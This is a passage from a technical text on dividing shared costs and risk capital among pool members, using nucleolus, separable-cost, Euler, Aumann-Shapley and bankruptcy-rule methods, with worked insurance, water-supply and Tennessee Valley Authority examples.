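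The choice between versions of the nucleolus also mattered in the Swedish water plan. If unit A acted alone, units H, K and L acted together, and units M and T acted together, the three groups would pay 88.62 million kronor in total, 4.80 million more than the joint scheme costs. No split can therefore save every group more than 1.60 million, and the ordinary nucleolus saves each group that amount. K would pay 5.00 million under the ordinary nucleolus, 3.94 million under the per-head version and 3.52 million under Young and colleagues' proportional version.

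### Marginal cost plus a share of the rest

The separable-cost methods need far fewer figures than the nucleolus. Member i's marginal cost, which is also its floor, is m_i = c(N) − c(N∖{i}). Each member pays m_i, and a formula divides the remainder, c(N) − Σ m_i. If the core is non-empty, the remainder is never negative, because every member pays at least its floor in any core split. In Example A the marginal costs are 2, 2 and 87, which leaves a remainder of 16.

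Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, describe two versions that the Tennessee Valley Authority considered in the 1930s. The equal charge method divides the remainder equally, which in Example A gives (7.33, 7.33, 92.33). The alternative cost avoided method divides it in proportion to c({i}) − m_i, the distance between member i's floor and ceiling. These distances are 8, 8 and 13, so member 1 pays 2 + 16 × 8 ÷ 29 = 6.41, and the full split is (6.41, 6.41, 94.17).

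With three members, the second formula has a simple justification, which Lemaire gives under the name "disruptive nucleolus". If member 1 left, it would lose its saving of 3.59, and the other two would pay 4.41 more. If member 3 left, it would lose 5.83 and the others would lose 7.17. In both cases the others lose 1.23 times as much as the member that leaves, so no member has a stronger threat than another.

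Equal charges can also coincide with the nucleolus. Lemaire's survey adds a third group to Borch's two companies, made up of 120 people, each facing a loss of 1 with probability 0.3. The three groups need 19, 32 and 51 alone and 87 together, and their marginal costs are 11.7, 23.5 and 42. Dividing the remaining 9.8 equally gives about (14.97, 26.77, 45.27). Every pair then saves 3.27, every single group saves more, and no split could save all three pairs more than 3.27.

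### The Tennessee Valley accounts

The Authority, a public corporation founded in 1933, built dams that served several purposes at once. The U.S. Code's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects* requires its board to work out how much of the cost to charge to flood control, navigation, power and other purposes. By the middle of the century it had made seven such allocations, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, and the Federal Power Commission had reviewed them independently. For 16 dams in operation in June 1945, the figures in millions of dollars were:

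| | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate system for this purpose | 225.5 | 227.7 | 374.9 |
| Direct cost in the actual system | 41.3 | 47.3 | 128.6 |
| Difference | 184.3 | 180.4 | 246.3 |
| Share of the joint cost | 103.7 | 103.7 | 138.3 |
| Total charge | 145.0 | 151.0 | 266.9 |

The differences are 30.2%, 29.5% and 40.3% of their total, and the Authority rounded these to 30, 30 and 40. It started from direct costs, which include only what it spent on a single purpose. A marginal cost would also include whatever it could have saved on the shared dams by dropping that purpose. The Authority assigned each purpose much less than a separate system would have cost. But its calculation included no system serving just two purposes, so it could not check whether any pair was assigned too much.

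*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) defends the approach by arguing that even a large change in how the common cost is divided changes the total charges much less. This holds for a member with a high marginal cost. In Example A, moving from equal charges to the alternative cost avoided method raises member 3's part of the remainder by 34% but its total charge by only 2%. Member 1's total charge, however, falls by 13%, so the defence is least convincing for small members. In the 16-dam system, the common cost was 61% of the total.

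### The cost gap method

Tijs and Driessen propose a formula that takes every group into account. The cost gap of a group is the part of its cost that its members' marginal costs don't cover:

g(S) = c(S) − Σ m_j, summed over the members of S.

Suppose the pool asks member i to pay more than m_i + g(S), where S is a group that includes i. Member i can threaten to leave with that group, charge each of its partners only their marginal cost and pay the rest itself. It would then pay exactly m_i + g(S). The most it can be expected to contribute to the remainder is therefore its smallest gap, w_i, over all the groups to which it belongs. The cost gap method divides the remainder in proportion to these limits:

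x_i = m_i + g(N) × w_i ÷ Σ w_j.

In Example A, the single members have gaps of 8, 8 and 13, and every larger group has a gap of 16. The limits are therefore 8, 8 and 13, and the method again gives (6.41, 6.41, 94.17). Tijs and Driessen prove that the method agrees with the alternative cost avoided method whenever costs are submodular. If no group has a smaller gap than the full pool, all the limits are equal and the method gives equal charges.

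With three members, the result is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. With four or more it may not be, because the gaps of larger groups limit what each member pays but not what several members pay together. In four-member simulations by Balog and colleagues, however, the result was nearly always in the core. In the Swedish data, H and L have a gap of 8.75 million kronor as a pair, less than L's own gap of 9.48 million, so the method lowers L's limit but no other. H, K and L would still pay about 29.65 million together, 2.39 million more than they would need as a separate group. Under the reservoir method, the excess is 2.54 million.

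Tijs and Driessen suggest how an arbitrator could respond when the cost gap method overcharges a group in a submodular pool. For any two members of the group that contribute to the savings, some split in the core charges one of them more than the cost gap method does and the other less. The arbitrator can threaten to use such a split without saying which member would be charged more. This might discourage the group from leaving, but the group would still be overcharged.

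### Two proportional formulas

Some pools divide c(N) in proportion to stand-alone costs or to marginal costs. The table compares both methods with the others on Example A. A negative figure in the last column means that some group pays more than its ceiling.

| Method | Members 1 and 2, each | Member 3 | Smallest saving of any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 6 | 95 | 4 |
| Cost gap | 6.41 | 94.17 | 3.59 |
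| Shapley value | 6.5 | 94 | 3.5 |
| Equal charge | 7.33 | 92.33 | 2.67 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 8.92 | 89.17 | 1.08 |
| Proportional to marginal cost | 2.35 | 102.30 | −2.30 |

Dividing in proportion to stand-alone cost gives every member the same discount, here 10.8%, so no single member can object as long as pooling saves something. But the formula doesn't account for hedging, which Balog and colleagues consider a serious drawback. In Example B, the formula gives the equal split, which overcharges members 1 and 2 as a pair.

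Dividing in proportion to marginal cost rewards hedging, but it multiplies every floor by the same factor. The floors in Example A add up to 91, so each has to rise by 17.6% for the total to reach 107. This adds only 0.35 to member 1's floor of 2, although its ceiling is 10. It adds 15.30 to member 3's floor of 87, which takes that member above its ceiling of 100. In Example B the marginal costs add up to exactly 24, so the same formula gives (10, 4, 10), the only acceptable split. In the pool of four members above, every marginal cost is zero, so the formula gives no answer.

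## Members who can take part by degrees: the Euler and Aumann-Shapley rules

The tests so far put each member either wholly inside a group or wholly outside it. But an insurer can pass half of every claim in a line of business to the pool and keep the other half, and a bank can halve a trading position. Once members can bring in part of their exposure, groups can include parts of members too, and a split of the capital that satisfies every group of whole members may overcharge some groups that include parts of members.

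### Groups that contain part of a member

Let t_i be the fraction of its exposure that member i brings to a group, and let r(t) be the capital that the combined loss Σ t_i L_i requires. When every fraction is 0 or 1, r(t) is the ordinary group cost c(S). A split is in the stronger core if it adds up to c(N) and

Σ t_i x_i ≤ r(t) for every choice of fractions between 0 and 1.

Game theorists call this set the fuzzy core. It is smaller than the ordinary core because more groups can object, as Tsanakas and Barnett (2003) point out in *Risk capital allocation and cooperative pricing of insurance liabilities*. The linear program described earlier for finding the strongest complaint tests this condition when its variables can take fractional values.

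In Example A, the nucleolus (6, 6, 95) fails the test. A group made up of members 1 and 2 in full and 13% of member 3's portfolio loses 20 in state 1, 7 + 13 = 20 in state 2, and less in the other states. It therefore needs capital of 20, but under the nucleolus it pays 12 + 12.35 = 24.35. Members 1 and 2 need only this slice of member 3's portfolio to get the whole saving of 13, so the slices compete with each other, as members 1 and 3 do in Example B.

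Whether anyone would act on such a complaint depends on who owns the slices. The other 87% of member 3's portfolio would need 87 of capital on its own but pays only 82.65 under the nucleolus, so it would lose the 4.35 that the breakaway group gains. If one insurer owns the whole portfolio, it can at best break even by splitting it, so it has no reason to. If different people control the policies or trades in the portfolio, the complaint is more serious.

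### Why only one split survives

Denault showed that if a coherent risk measure is smooth, the stronger core contains exactly one split. "Smooth" means that, at full participation, capital has a definite rate of change with respect to each member's exposure.

Suppose that x is an acceptable split, and consider the difference r(t) − Σ t_i x_i. It is never negative, and it is zero when everyone takes part in full. Positive homogeneity multiplies both terms by the same factor when all the fractions grow together, so the difference can't be negative for fractions above 1 either. Full participation is therefore a lowest point with room to move in every direction, and a smooth function is flat at such a point. This forces

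x_i = ∂r/∂t_i, evaluated where every t_i is 1.

Each member pays the rate at which total capital grows when its own exposure increases slightly. This is the Euler rule, or gradient rule, and no other split can qualify.

The name comes from the theorem that makes the shares add up. By positive homogeneity, r(kt) = k × r(t) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and then setting k and every t_i to 1, gives

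Σ ∂r/∂t_i = c(N).

The ceilings follow from subadditivity. If the full pool takes on an extra amount h of some group t, its capital rises by at most h × r(t), the capital the extra amount would need alone. For small h the rise is h × Σ t_i x_i, so Σ t_i x_i ≤ r(t).

Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, prove that these links also hold in reverse. Under their smoothness conditions, if the shares always add up, the measure must be positively homogeneous, and if the ceilings also always hold, it must be subadditive too. Equal treatment has no such counterpart, and the Euler rule can charge different amounts to members who add the same capital to every whole group.

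### Formulas for common risk measures

If capital is m standard deviations of the pool's loss, the Euler rule gives

x_i = m × Cov(L_i, L_N) ÷ σ(L_N),

where σ is the standard deviation. This is the covariance shortcut that gave Borch's two companies margins of 5.4 and 9.6.

For expected shortfall, each member pays its own average loss in the pool's worst cases:

x_i = the average of L_i over the worst stated fraction of outcomes for L_N.

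When member i grows by 1%, its loss grows by 1% in every simulated year. As long as the same years remain the worst for the pool, the pool's average loss in those years rises by 1% of member i's average loss in them. To find each member's share, the analyst therefore sorts the years by the pool's loss and averages the member's losses over the worst ones. One sort is enough for all the members, and the analyst doesn't need a table of group costs.

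In Example A the worst quarter of cases is state 2, so the rule assigns each member its loss in that state, which gives (3, 4, 100). This split already passed the test for whole groups, and it is the only one that also passes for fractional groups. Member 3 pays its full stand-alone cost, and the small members share the saving of 13.

Under this rule, a member's share depends only on its losses in the pool's worst cases. If member 1's loss in state 1 rose from 10 to 96, the pool would lose only 106 in that state. Member 1 would then need 96 of capital on its own, but its share would stay at 3.

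The corresponding formula for value-at-risk averages member i's loss over the scenarios in which the pool loses exactly the value-at-risk. A simulation usually contains just one such scenario, so in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, Tasche (2007) recommends also including nearby scenarios, with less weight the further the pool's loss is from the value-at-risk. The resulting shares add up to slightly more or less than the capital, so some practitioners rescale them. Expected shortfall is easier to handle, but Tasche cites a 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba in which the estimated shares were very volatile under both measures.

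Tsanakas and Barnett give a formula for a wider family of coherent measures. Each member pays its expected loss after a change in the probabilities that gives more weight to outcomes that are bad for the pool:

x_i = E[L_i × D],

where the weight D depends on how the pool's loss ranks among all its possible losses and averages 1. Expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases gives those cases a weight of 100 and all others a weight of zero. A gentler member of the family lets the weight grow exponentially with the rank, so that the worst outcome might count 20 times as much as the best. Every bad year then affects the shares to some degree. Tsanakas and Barnett apply the formula to insurers that pass very large risks, such as terrorism, to a common pool, and interpret each share as the premium an insurer pays for its cover.

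### Growing the whole pool from nothing

The Euler rule looks only at the last small step to full size. The Aumann-Shapley value, named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, averages each member's marginal cost over the pool's whole growth. All members start at zero and grow together in fixed proportions:

x_i = ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂t_i (γ, …, γ) dγ,

where γ is the fraction of full size that the pool has reached. Scaringi and Bianchetti describe it as the Shapley value with infinitely small additions.

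If capital is positively homogeneous, a pool scaled down to any fraction of its size has the same marginal costs as the full pool. Averaging those costs therefore leaves them unchanged, and the Aumann-Shapley value equals the Euler rule. The two differ when capital doesn't grow in proportion to exposure, as happens under many official formulas.

Sui and Tang (2026), in *RiskTrace*, give an example with two trades of sizes w₁ and w₂. The capital required is the larger of 2 + w₁ + w₂ and 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂. At full size, w₁ = w₂ = 1, the second expression applies and the requirement is 6. The marginal costs are 3 and 2, so the Euler shares add up to only 5. For the Aumann-Shapley value, the first expression applies until the trades reach a third of full size, with marginal costs of 1 and 1, and the second applies after that. The shares are therefore ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 3 = 2.33 and ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.67,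 which add up to 4. The remaining 2 is the capital required even with no trades, and somebody has to divide it by a separate rule.

Sui and Tang analysed mathematical versions of eleven capital and margin frameworks in this way. The Euler shares didn't add up to the total in seven, including the standard formula for European insurers, where allowances for deferred taxes and future bonuses don't scale with the business. The Aumann-Shapley value worked in ten, though only for some portfolios in four of them. It failed under a Basel formula for market risk that can jump when it switches from one calculation to another, because there is no rate of change at the jump. The ordinary Shapley value, which compares only whole groups, worked in all eleven, with restrictions in three.

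### When two states tie for the worst

Kinks occur even under coherent measures. Buch and Dorfleitner cite a result by Fischer that a coherent measure with no kinks would have to be linear, so pooling would never save any capital. For the standard deviation, the only kink is at a pool whose total loss is certain. Measures calculated from a table of scenarios have many more, because a kink can occur where the pool loses the same amount in two scenarios.

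Suppose member 1 loses 2 in one state and 9 in the other, while member 2 loses 7 and 0. The pool loses 9 in both states, and its capital equals its largest loss. If member 1 grows slightly, the second state becomes the worst and capital grows at a rate of 9. If member 2 grows instead, the first state becomes the worst and the rate is 7. Charging the members these rates would collect 16 for a pool that needs 9. The rates at which capital falls when a member shrinks are 2 and 0, so charging those would collect too little.

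With a tie, the stronger core contains more than one split. Here it consists of (2, 7), (9, 0) and everything between them. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019), in *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems*, select one of these splits by going back to orders of joining:

1. Cut each member's exposure into n equal slices.
2. Add all the slices to the pool one at a time, in random order, and charge each member for the capital its slices add.
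3. Average the charges over all possible orders.
4. Let n grow without limit.

If each member is a single slice, the average is the Shapley value. As the number of slices grows, the members take part to nearly equal degrees throughout nearly every order, so the only states that matter are those that tie for the worst when everyone takes part in full. Each member's average approaches a weighted average of its losses in those states. Each state's weight is the fraction of small departures from equal participation that make it the worst state.

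When two states tie, each is the worst for half of the departures, so both get a weight of ½, and the split in the example is (5.5, 3.5). A tie also occurs in Example A when capital is the expected shortfall in the worst half of cases. State 2 is one of the two worst states, but states 3 and 4 tie for second place. Averaging states 2 and 3 gives (4.5, 2, 99.5), and averaging states 2 and 4 gives (1.5, 5, 99.5). The repaired rule gives the mean of these two splits, (3, 3.5, 99.5).

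The weights can be unequal when more states tie. In an example that Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde work through, four states have a pool loss of 1:

| Member losses | When this state is the worst | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Member 1 takes part most, member 3 least | 1/6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Member 3 takes part most, member 1 least | 1/6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Member 2 takes part most | 1/3 |
| (1, −1, 1) | Member 2 takes part least | 1/3 |

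The six possible rankings of the three members by participation are equally likely, so the weights come from counting rankings. The split is (½, 0, ½). Member 2 pays nothing because its loss in the third state and its gain in the fourth cancel out.

The repaired split is always in the stronger core, and it equals the Euler rule whenever that rule is defined. But the shares are still unstable near a tie. If member 1's loss of 9 in the two-member example were 9.1, the split would be (9.1, 0), and if it were 8.9, the split would be (2, 7). An estimation error of about 1% can therefore move most of the capital from one member to the other. An analyst who finds two very different scenarios close to the top of the list should report both sets of shares.

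### Insurance risks that do not scale

An insurer that doubles a line of business normally sells twice as many policies rather than doubling every existing claim. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016), in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, study how this affects the rules above.

For Borch's companies, doubling every claim would double the joint margin from 15 to 30. Doubling the number of people insured would double the variance from 25 to 50, so the margin would rise only to 21.2. When growth means more people, capital at full size grows at rates of 2.7 and 4.8, which add up to half of the 15 required. The Aumann-Shapley value also averages in the higher rates that apply while the pool is small, and it gives 5.4 and 9.6, the same split as the Euler rule with scaled claims.

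The agreement no longer holds when lines of business differ in kind. In one of their examples, capital is the standard deviation of the total loss, and each of two lines combines independent claims with a shock that hits all its policies at once. In line 1, independent claims contribute 0.1 to the variance and the shock contributes 0.01. In line 2, the contributions are 0.01 and 1. The Aumann-Shapley shares are 0.190 for line 1 and 0.868 for line 2. A group made up of all of line 1 and half the policies of line 2 would pay 0.190 + 0.434 = 0.624 but would need only 0.604 on its own, so the split is outside the core.

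Line 1 pays too much because independent claims dominate the risk of a small pool. Their variance is proportional to the pool's size, while the variance from the shocks is proportional to its square. The Aumann-Shapley value averages over all pool sizes, so it charges line 1 for a risk that matters much less at full size. The value is sure to be in the core only if capital is concave, which means roughly that each further expansion needs no more extra capital than the one before.

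As a remedy, Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich propose applying the Euler rule as if claims did scale, which gives 0.104 and 0.954 in the example. Many insurers already do this. Although the assumption is wrong for their business, the split is still in the core when they measure risk by the standard deviation or expected shortfall. Half the people in Borch's first company would need a margin of 6.4 on their own, whereas a half share of everybody's claims would need only 4.5. Real groups therefore have less reason to leave the pool than the imaginary groups, made up of shares of everybody's claims, that the Euler rule already satisfies. Under value-at-risk the core can be empty, because a small enough group is so unlikely to have a claim that its value-at-risk is zero.

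### Deciding which business to expand

Managers often compare business units by expected profit divided by allocated capital. Tasche asks when they can rely on this comparison. For it to be reliable, slightly expanding a unit whose return is above the pool's should raise the pool's return, and slightly expanding a unit whose return is below the pool's should lower it.

Write μ_i for member i's expected profit, M for the pool's profit and r for its capital. Expanding member i slightly changes the pool's return M ÷ r at the rate

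(μ_i × r − M × ∂r/∂t_i) ÷ r².

If expanding a member requires more capital, a small expansion raises the pool's return on capital exactly when the member's return, μ_i ÷ (∂r/∂t_i), is greater than the pool's, M ÷ r. The Euler shares therefore always give the right signal about whether expanding a member would raise the pool's return. Tasche proves that, for a smooth risk measure, no other shares do so for every possible set of profits.

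Suppose the members of Example A expect profits of 0.5, 0.5 and 9.7, which makes the pool's return 10.7 ÷ 107 = 10%.

| Member | Return on Shapley share | Return on Euler share | Pool's return if the member grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 16.7% | 10.02% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 9.7% | 9.97% |

The Shapley shares suggest expanding member 3 and shrinking the other two, which is the wrong way round for all three members.

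Tasche also divides each member's Euler share by the member's stand-alone cost. In Example A the ratios are 30%, 40% and 100%, and the ratio for the whole pool is 107 ÷ 120 = 89%. If a member's ratio is below the pool's, slightly increasing that member's participation lowers the pool's ratio, so the member can still add diversification.

The signal is reliable only for small changes. If member 1 grows by more than two-thirds, state 3 replaces state 2 as the worst, and each further addition of member 1's original size needs capital of 6 instead of 3. The added business earns 8.3% on that capital, so it lowers the pool's return, which is back at 10% when member 1 has tripled. Member 3 earns less than 10% on its Euler share, which suggests closing it, but without it the pool would earn 1 on capital of 20, a return of 5%. For changes this large, managers should compare the whole pool's profit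 and capital before and after.

A high return on capital may also be the wrong goal. Cutting member 3 to 13% of its size would raise the pool's return to 11.3%, but expected profit would fall from 10.7 to 2.26. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the owners can earn with the capital they get back, which the shares don't measure.

The test itself doesn't work for insurance that grows by adding policies. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich show that expanding every line in proportion never lowers the return on capital, so an insurer with no limits would keep growing. They replace the test with one that holds total capital fixed. Moving a small amount of business from lines with a below-average return on their Euler share to lines with an above-average return then doesn't reduce expected profit, provided the shares come from the version with scaled claims.

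In *Suitability of capital allocations for performance measurement*, Kromer and Overbeck find that rules which pass tests of this kind generally exist only under strict assumptions about the risk measure. They reformulate the test so that a known rule passes without those assumptions. Tasche reports two criticisms that are more basic. Schwaiger argued in 2006 that the Euler rule doesn't fit the decentralised way in which large institutions manage risk, and Gründl and Schmeiser concluded in 2007 that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all. Decentralisation is a real difficulty because one desk's share depends on every other desk's positions, so it can change even when the desk's own manager does nothing.

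The shares that maximise profit can also differ from the Euler shares. *A tale of two allocations* (Mohammed and Furman, 2026) compares the Euler rule for expected shortfall with a rule that averages each member's percentage of the pool's loss over the worst cases. Suppose two members lose 10 and 10 in one of two equally likely worst cases, and 60 and 20 in the other. Their average losses are 35 and 15, so the Euler rule charges member 1 70% of the capital. Member 1's percentage of the loss is 50% in one case and 75% in the other, so the alternative charges it 62.5%. The Euler rule charges more than the alternative to members whose percentage of the loss grows as the pool's losses get worse. Mohammed and Furman note that Bauer and Zanjani interpreted the alternative in 2016 as the split that maximises profit, so a firm that sets prices from Euler shares of expected shortfall may not be maximising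 its profit.

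## When the total is set in advance

The methods so far divide c(N), the capital that the pool's own risk measure requires. But the total is often set in another way. A regulator may add a surcharge, a board may aim for a particular credit rating, or a contract may fix the sum. This total, K, may be higher or lower than c(N).

The right way to divide K depends on whether the members pay into it or draw on it. Insurers that fund a joint reserve want small shares, while underwriting units that can sell only as much cover as their allotted capital supports want large ones. In Example A, the split (10, 10, 87) is the worst in the core for members 1 and 2 if they are paying, but if they are receiving capital, it gives them everything they would need alone.

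### The largest total the members will accept

Suppose the members contribute, and K rises above 107 while every other group cost stays the same. The largest K that no group would refuse is the solution to a linear program:

maximise Σ x_i, subject to x(S) ≤ c(S) for every group S except N.

In Example A, member 2 accepts at most 10, and members 1 and 3 together accept at most 105, so K can't exceed 115. When K is 115, both limits are reached, so member 2 pays exactly 10. By the same argument with members 1 and 2 exchanged, member 1 also pays 10, so the only acceptable allocation is (10, 10, 95).

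In general, the Bondareva-Shapley condition only just holds at the largest K, so this K equals the smallest value of Σ λ_S c(S) over the balanced families of smaller groups.

For any member i, the room above c(N) is at most c({i}) + c(N∖{i}) − c(N), the amount saved when i joins the others. For member 1 of Example A this is 10 + 105 − 107 = 8. In Example B it is 10 + 14 − 24 = 0, so any surcharge gives some group a reason to leave. The same is true of any pool with a member whose loss is certain, because that member saves nothing by joining.

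Zou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, interpret the room as the highest tax a pool can bear without losing anyone. In Example A, this tax is 8 ÷ 107, or about 7.5%. They show that it is fast to calculate when costs are submodular, but NP-hard for some other costs, even where finding a split in the core is easy.

When the core is empty, the limit is below c(N), and an outside sponsor would have to pay the difference. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) calls this amount the cost of stability. Zou and colleagues prove that it always equals the number of members times the smallest exit fee per departing member. In the earlier pool with an empty core, this is 3 × ⅔ = 2, the same as the subsidy.

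All of this assumes that a departing group would escape the increase. If a regulator raises every insurer's requirement by 10%, the ceilings also rise by 10%, and Example A's pool can collect 117.7 without giving any group more reason to leave than it had at 107. Fixed ceilings are appropriate when a surcharge applies only to the pool. Members should also consider whether the extra capital makes the pool safer. In Example A it doesn't, because 107 already covers the largest loss. A pool that uses expected shortfall does become safer, and a group might reasonably pay a little more than its old ceiling for the added protection.

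### Who pays for an increase

Under the Shapley value, each member pays an equal share of any increase in the total, because the cost of the full pool affects only the member who joins last, and each member joins last in one out of every n orders. In Example A, members 1 and 3 together pay 100.5 when K is 107, plus two-thirds of anything above that. They reach their joint ceiling of 105 when K is 113.75, and the split is outside the core for any higher K. Shares proportional to stand-alone cost stay in the core slightly longer. Members 1 and 3 then pay eleven-twelfths of K, which passes 105 when K is about 114.5.

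The versions of the nucleolus stay in the core all the way to 115, but they distribute the increase very differently:

| Rule | K = 107 | K = 111 | K = 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | (6, 6, 95) | (8, 8, 95) | (10, 10, 95) |
| Nucleolus per head | (7.33, 7.33, 92.33) | (8.67, 8.67, 93.67) | (10, 10, 95) |
| Nucleolus by size | (9.33, 9.33, 88.33) | (9.67, 9.67, 91.67) | (10, 10, 95) |
| Nucleolus by possible saving | (10, 10, 87) | (10, 10, 91) | (10, 10, 95) |
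| Shapley value | (6.5, 6.5, 94) | (7.83, 7.83, 95.33) | (9.17, 9.17, 96.67) |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | (8.92, 8.92, 89.17) | (9.25, 9.25, 92.5) | (9.58, 9.58, 95.83) |

The ordinary nucleolus charges the whole increase to the two small members. The per-head version divides it equally among all three. The version by size divides each group's saving by the sum of its members' stand-alone costs, and member 3 then pays ten-twelfths of the increase. The version by possible saving, which is the proportional nucleolus of Young and colleagues, charges the whole increase to member 3, because member 3 already had the whole saving under that rule.

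Young and colleagues question whether it is fair for members with very different stakes to bear equal parts of an unforeseen expense, and suggest dividing it in proportion to what each member saves by taking part. No single member then pays more than its stand-alone cost until the entire saving is gone, but a group can. If Example A's pool starts from the Shapley value, the members save 3.5, 3.5 and 6. If the increase is divided in those proportions, a pair goes above its ceiling once K passes about 113.2, sooner than under equal sharing. If it is divided in proportion to stand-alone cost, this happens at about 111.9.

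The reason for the increase is probably a better guide to sharing it than any general principle. Equal shares suit an expense that doesn't depend on the members' exposures. A margin for errors in the loss model grows with exposure, which is an argument for shares by size. Equal sharing also works badly for large reductions. If K fell below 87.5 and the pool used the Shapley value, members 1 and 2 would have negative shares, even though they hedge nobody in the state where they lose most.

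### When a larger bill lowers somebody's share

Members usually agree on a method before they know the final total, and once they agree, they give up their alternatives. Young and colleagues therefore regard it as elementary that nobody should pay less if K rises and no other group cost changes. Otherwise, a member could gain from the pool's waste. Game theorists call this requirement aggregate monotonicity. It is weaker than strong monotonicity, which also covers changes in the costs of smaller groups.

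The nucleolus can break this requirement. Nimrod Megiddo showed this in 1974 with a nine-player game, and the Swedish water plan is a practical example. When an overrun raises the total from 83.82 to 87.82 million kronor, the nucleolus reduces the charge for Kävlinge and Lomma, unit K in the plan, from 5.00 to 4.51 million. The other five units pay more.

The group costs explain this. At first, the nucleolus charges a third of each extra krona to the units of Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together. But the group of everyone except Helsingborg and the group of everyone except Lund both have little saving left. To protect those two groups, Helsingborg and Lund must each pay two-ninths of the krona. Their combined four-ninths is more than the third charged to all three units, so Kävlinge's charge falls by a ninth of a krona.

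An overrun of 4 million also leaves the core empty, since the six units would accept at most about 87.02 million in total. But the empty core doesn't explain the anomaly, because the nucleolus already charges Kävlinge only about 4.50 million when the total is 87.02 million and an acceptable split still exists.

The reservoir method, which charges marginal costs and divides the remainder, has the same fault. The overrun of 4 million raises the marginal cost of each of the six units by 4 million, or 24 million in all, so the remainder shrinks by 20 million. Kävlinge had been paying more than a sixth of the remainder. Its payment towards the remainder falls by slightly more than its marginal cost rises, so its total charge drops from 5.62 to 5.46 million.

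The per-head nucleolus avoids the problem. It can be calculated by starting from the largest acceptable total and taking the same amount off every share until the shares add up to K, so a higher K means a smaller deduction for everyone. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2020), in *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli*, prove that no other weighted version of the nucleolus divides every change in K equally. They also show that changes can be divided in any other fixed proportions by giving each member a number and dividing each group's saving by the sum of its members' numbers. Using stand-alone costs as the numbers gives the version by size in the table.

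*Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (Calleja, Rafels and Tijs, 2012) proves that a rule can stay in the core and never lower a member's charge when the total rises. The same rule can also treat equal members equally and charge a member who brings no saving exactly its own cost.

Meeting both requirements rules out some splits. Calleja, Rafels and Tijs, in *The aggregate-monotonic core*, study which splits such rules can still produce. In Example A, any such rule has to charge (10, 10, 95) when K is 115, so it can't charge member 3 more than 95 when K is 107. This excludes the Euler split, (3, 4, 100). A pool that starts from that split and later faces a surcharge of 8 must either reduce member 3's charge or overcharge some group.

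### Members who draw on the capital

Now suppose that the members of Example A are business units asking for capital. Each asks for what it would need alone, so the claims are 10, 10 and 100, and the board has 107 to hand out. This is a claims problem, the same one a court faces when a bankrupt's estate is too small to pay the creditors. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, give the formulas for the usual rules:

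- The proportional rule pays everyone the same percentage of their claim.
- Equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed.
- Equal losses takes the same amount off every claim, except that nobody gets less than zero.
- The Talmud's rule applies equal awards to half of each claim when K is at most half of all the claims. Otherwise it pays half of every claim and divides the rest by equal losses.

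| K | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (2.5, 2.5, 25) | (10, 10, 10) | (0, 0, 30) | (5, 5, 20) |
| 60 | (5, 5, 50) | (10, 10, 40) | (0, 0, 60) | (5, 5, 50) |
| 100 | (8.33, 8.33, 83.33) | (10, 10, 80) | (3.33, 3.33, 93.33) | (5, 5, 90) |
| 107 | (8.92, 8.92, 89.17) | (10, 10, 87) | (5.67, 5.67, 95.67) | (5.67, 5.67, 95.67) |

Equal awards favours small claimants and equal losses favours large ones. The choice matters most when capital is scarce. At K = 30, equal losses leaves the small units with no capital, while equal awards meets their claims in full.

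Like the proportional formula for contributions, all four rules leave out hedging, so each gives the equal split in Example B. That is reasonable for a court dividing what is left after the losses have happened, but less suitable for a board that wants to encourage units to offset each other's risks.

### The Talmud's rule and the nucleolus

The Talmud describes three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. They share an estate of 100 equally, receive 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200, and receive 50, 100 and 150 from an estate of 300 (Kroupa, 2020, *The Nucleolus*). According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, writers debated for 1,500 years what method could produce all three divisions, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved the problem convincingly in the 1980s.

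Their solution starts from another Talmudic rule, for two people who claim the same garment. Each concedes whatever part they don't claim, and they divide the contested part equally. The estate rule is the only one under which every pair of creditors divides its combined award this way. In the last line of the table, members 1 and 3 receive 101.33 together. Member 3 claims 100 and concedes 1.33 to member 1. Member 1 claims 10 and concedes 91.33 to member 3. They contest the remaining 8.67 and get 4.33 each, so member 1 has 5.67 and member 3 has 95.67.

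Aumann and Maschler also proved that this rule is the nucleolus of a cooperative game. In that game, a group of creditors can count on whatever would be left of the estate if everyone else were paid in full, or nothing if the others' claims exhaust it. When the same game is written as a cost table, each group's cost is the sum of its members' claims, capped at K.

For Example A, this table differs from the capital table only in the two pairs that include member 3, which each cost 107 instead of 105. This change moves the nucleolus from (6, 6, 95) to (5.67, 5.67, 95.67). The Talmud's rule therefore gives the same result as the nucleolus when the analyst knows only the stand-alone costs and the total.

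Claimants on the capital have a reason to exaggerate their needs, because a larger claim never reduces the award under any of these rules. Zumer and colleagues study the case where claimants bear a cost for each unit they claim, and a false unit costs at least as much as a true one. Honest claims are the best choice only if proving a true unit costs no more than the smallest amount it could add to the award, and claiming a false unit costs at least the largest amount it could add.

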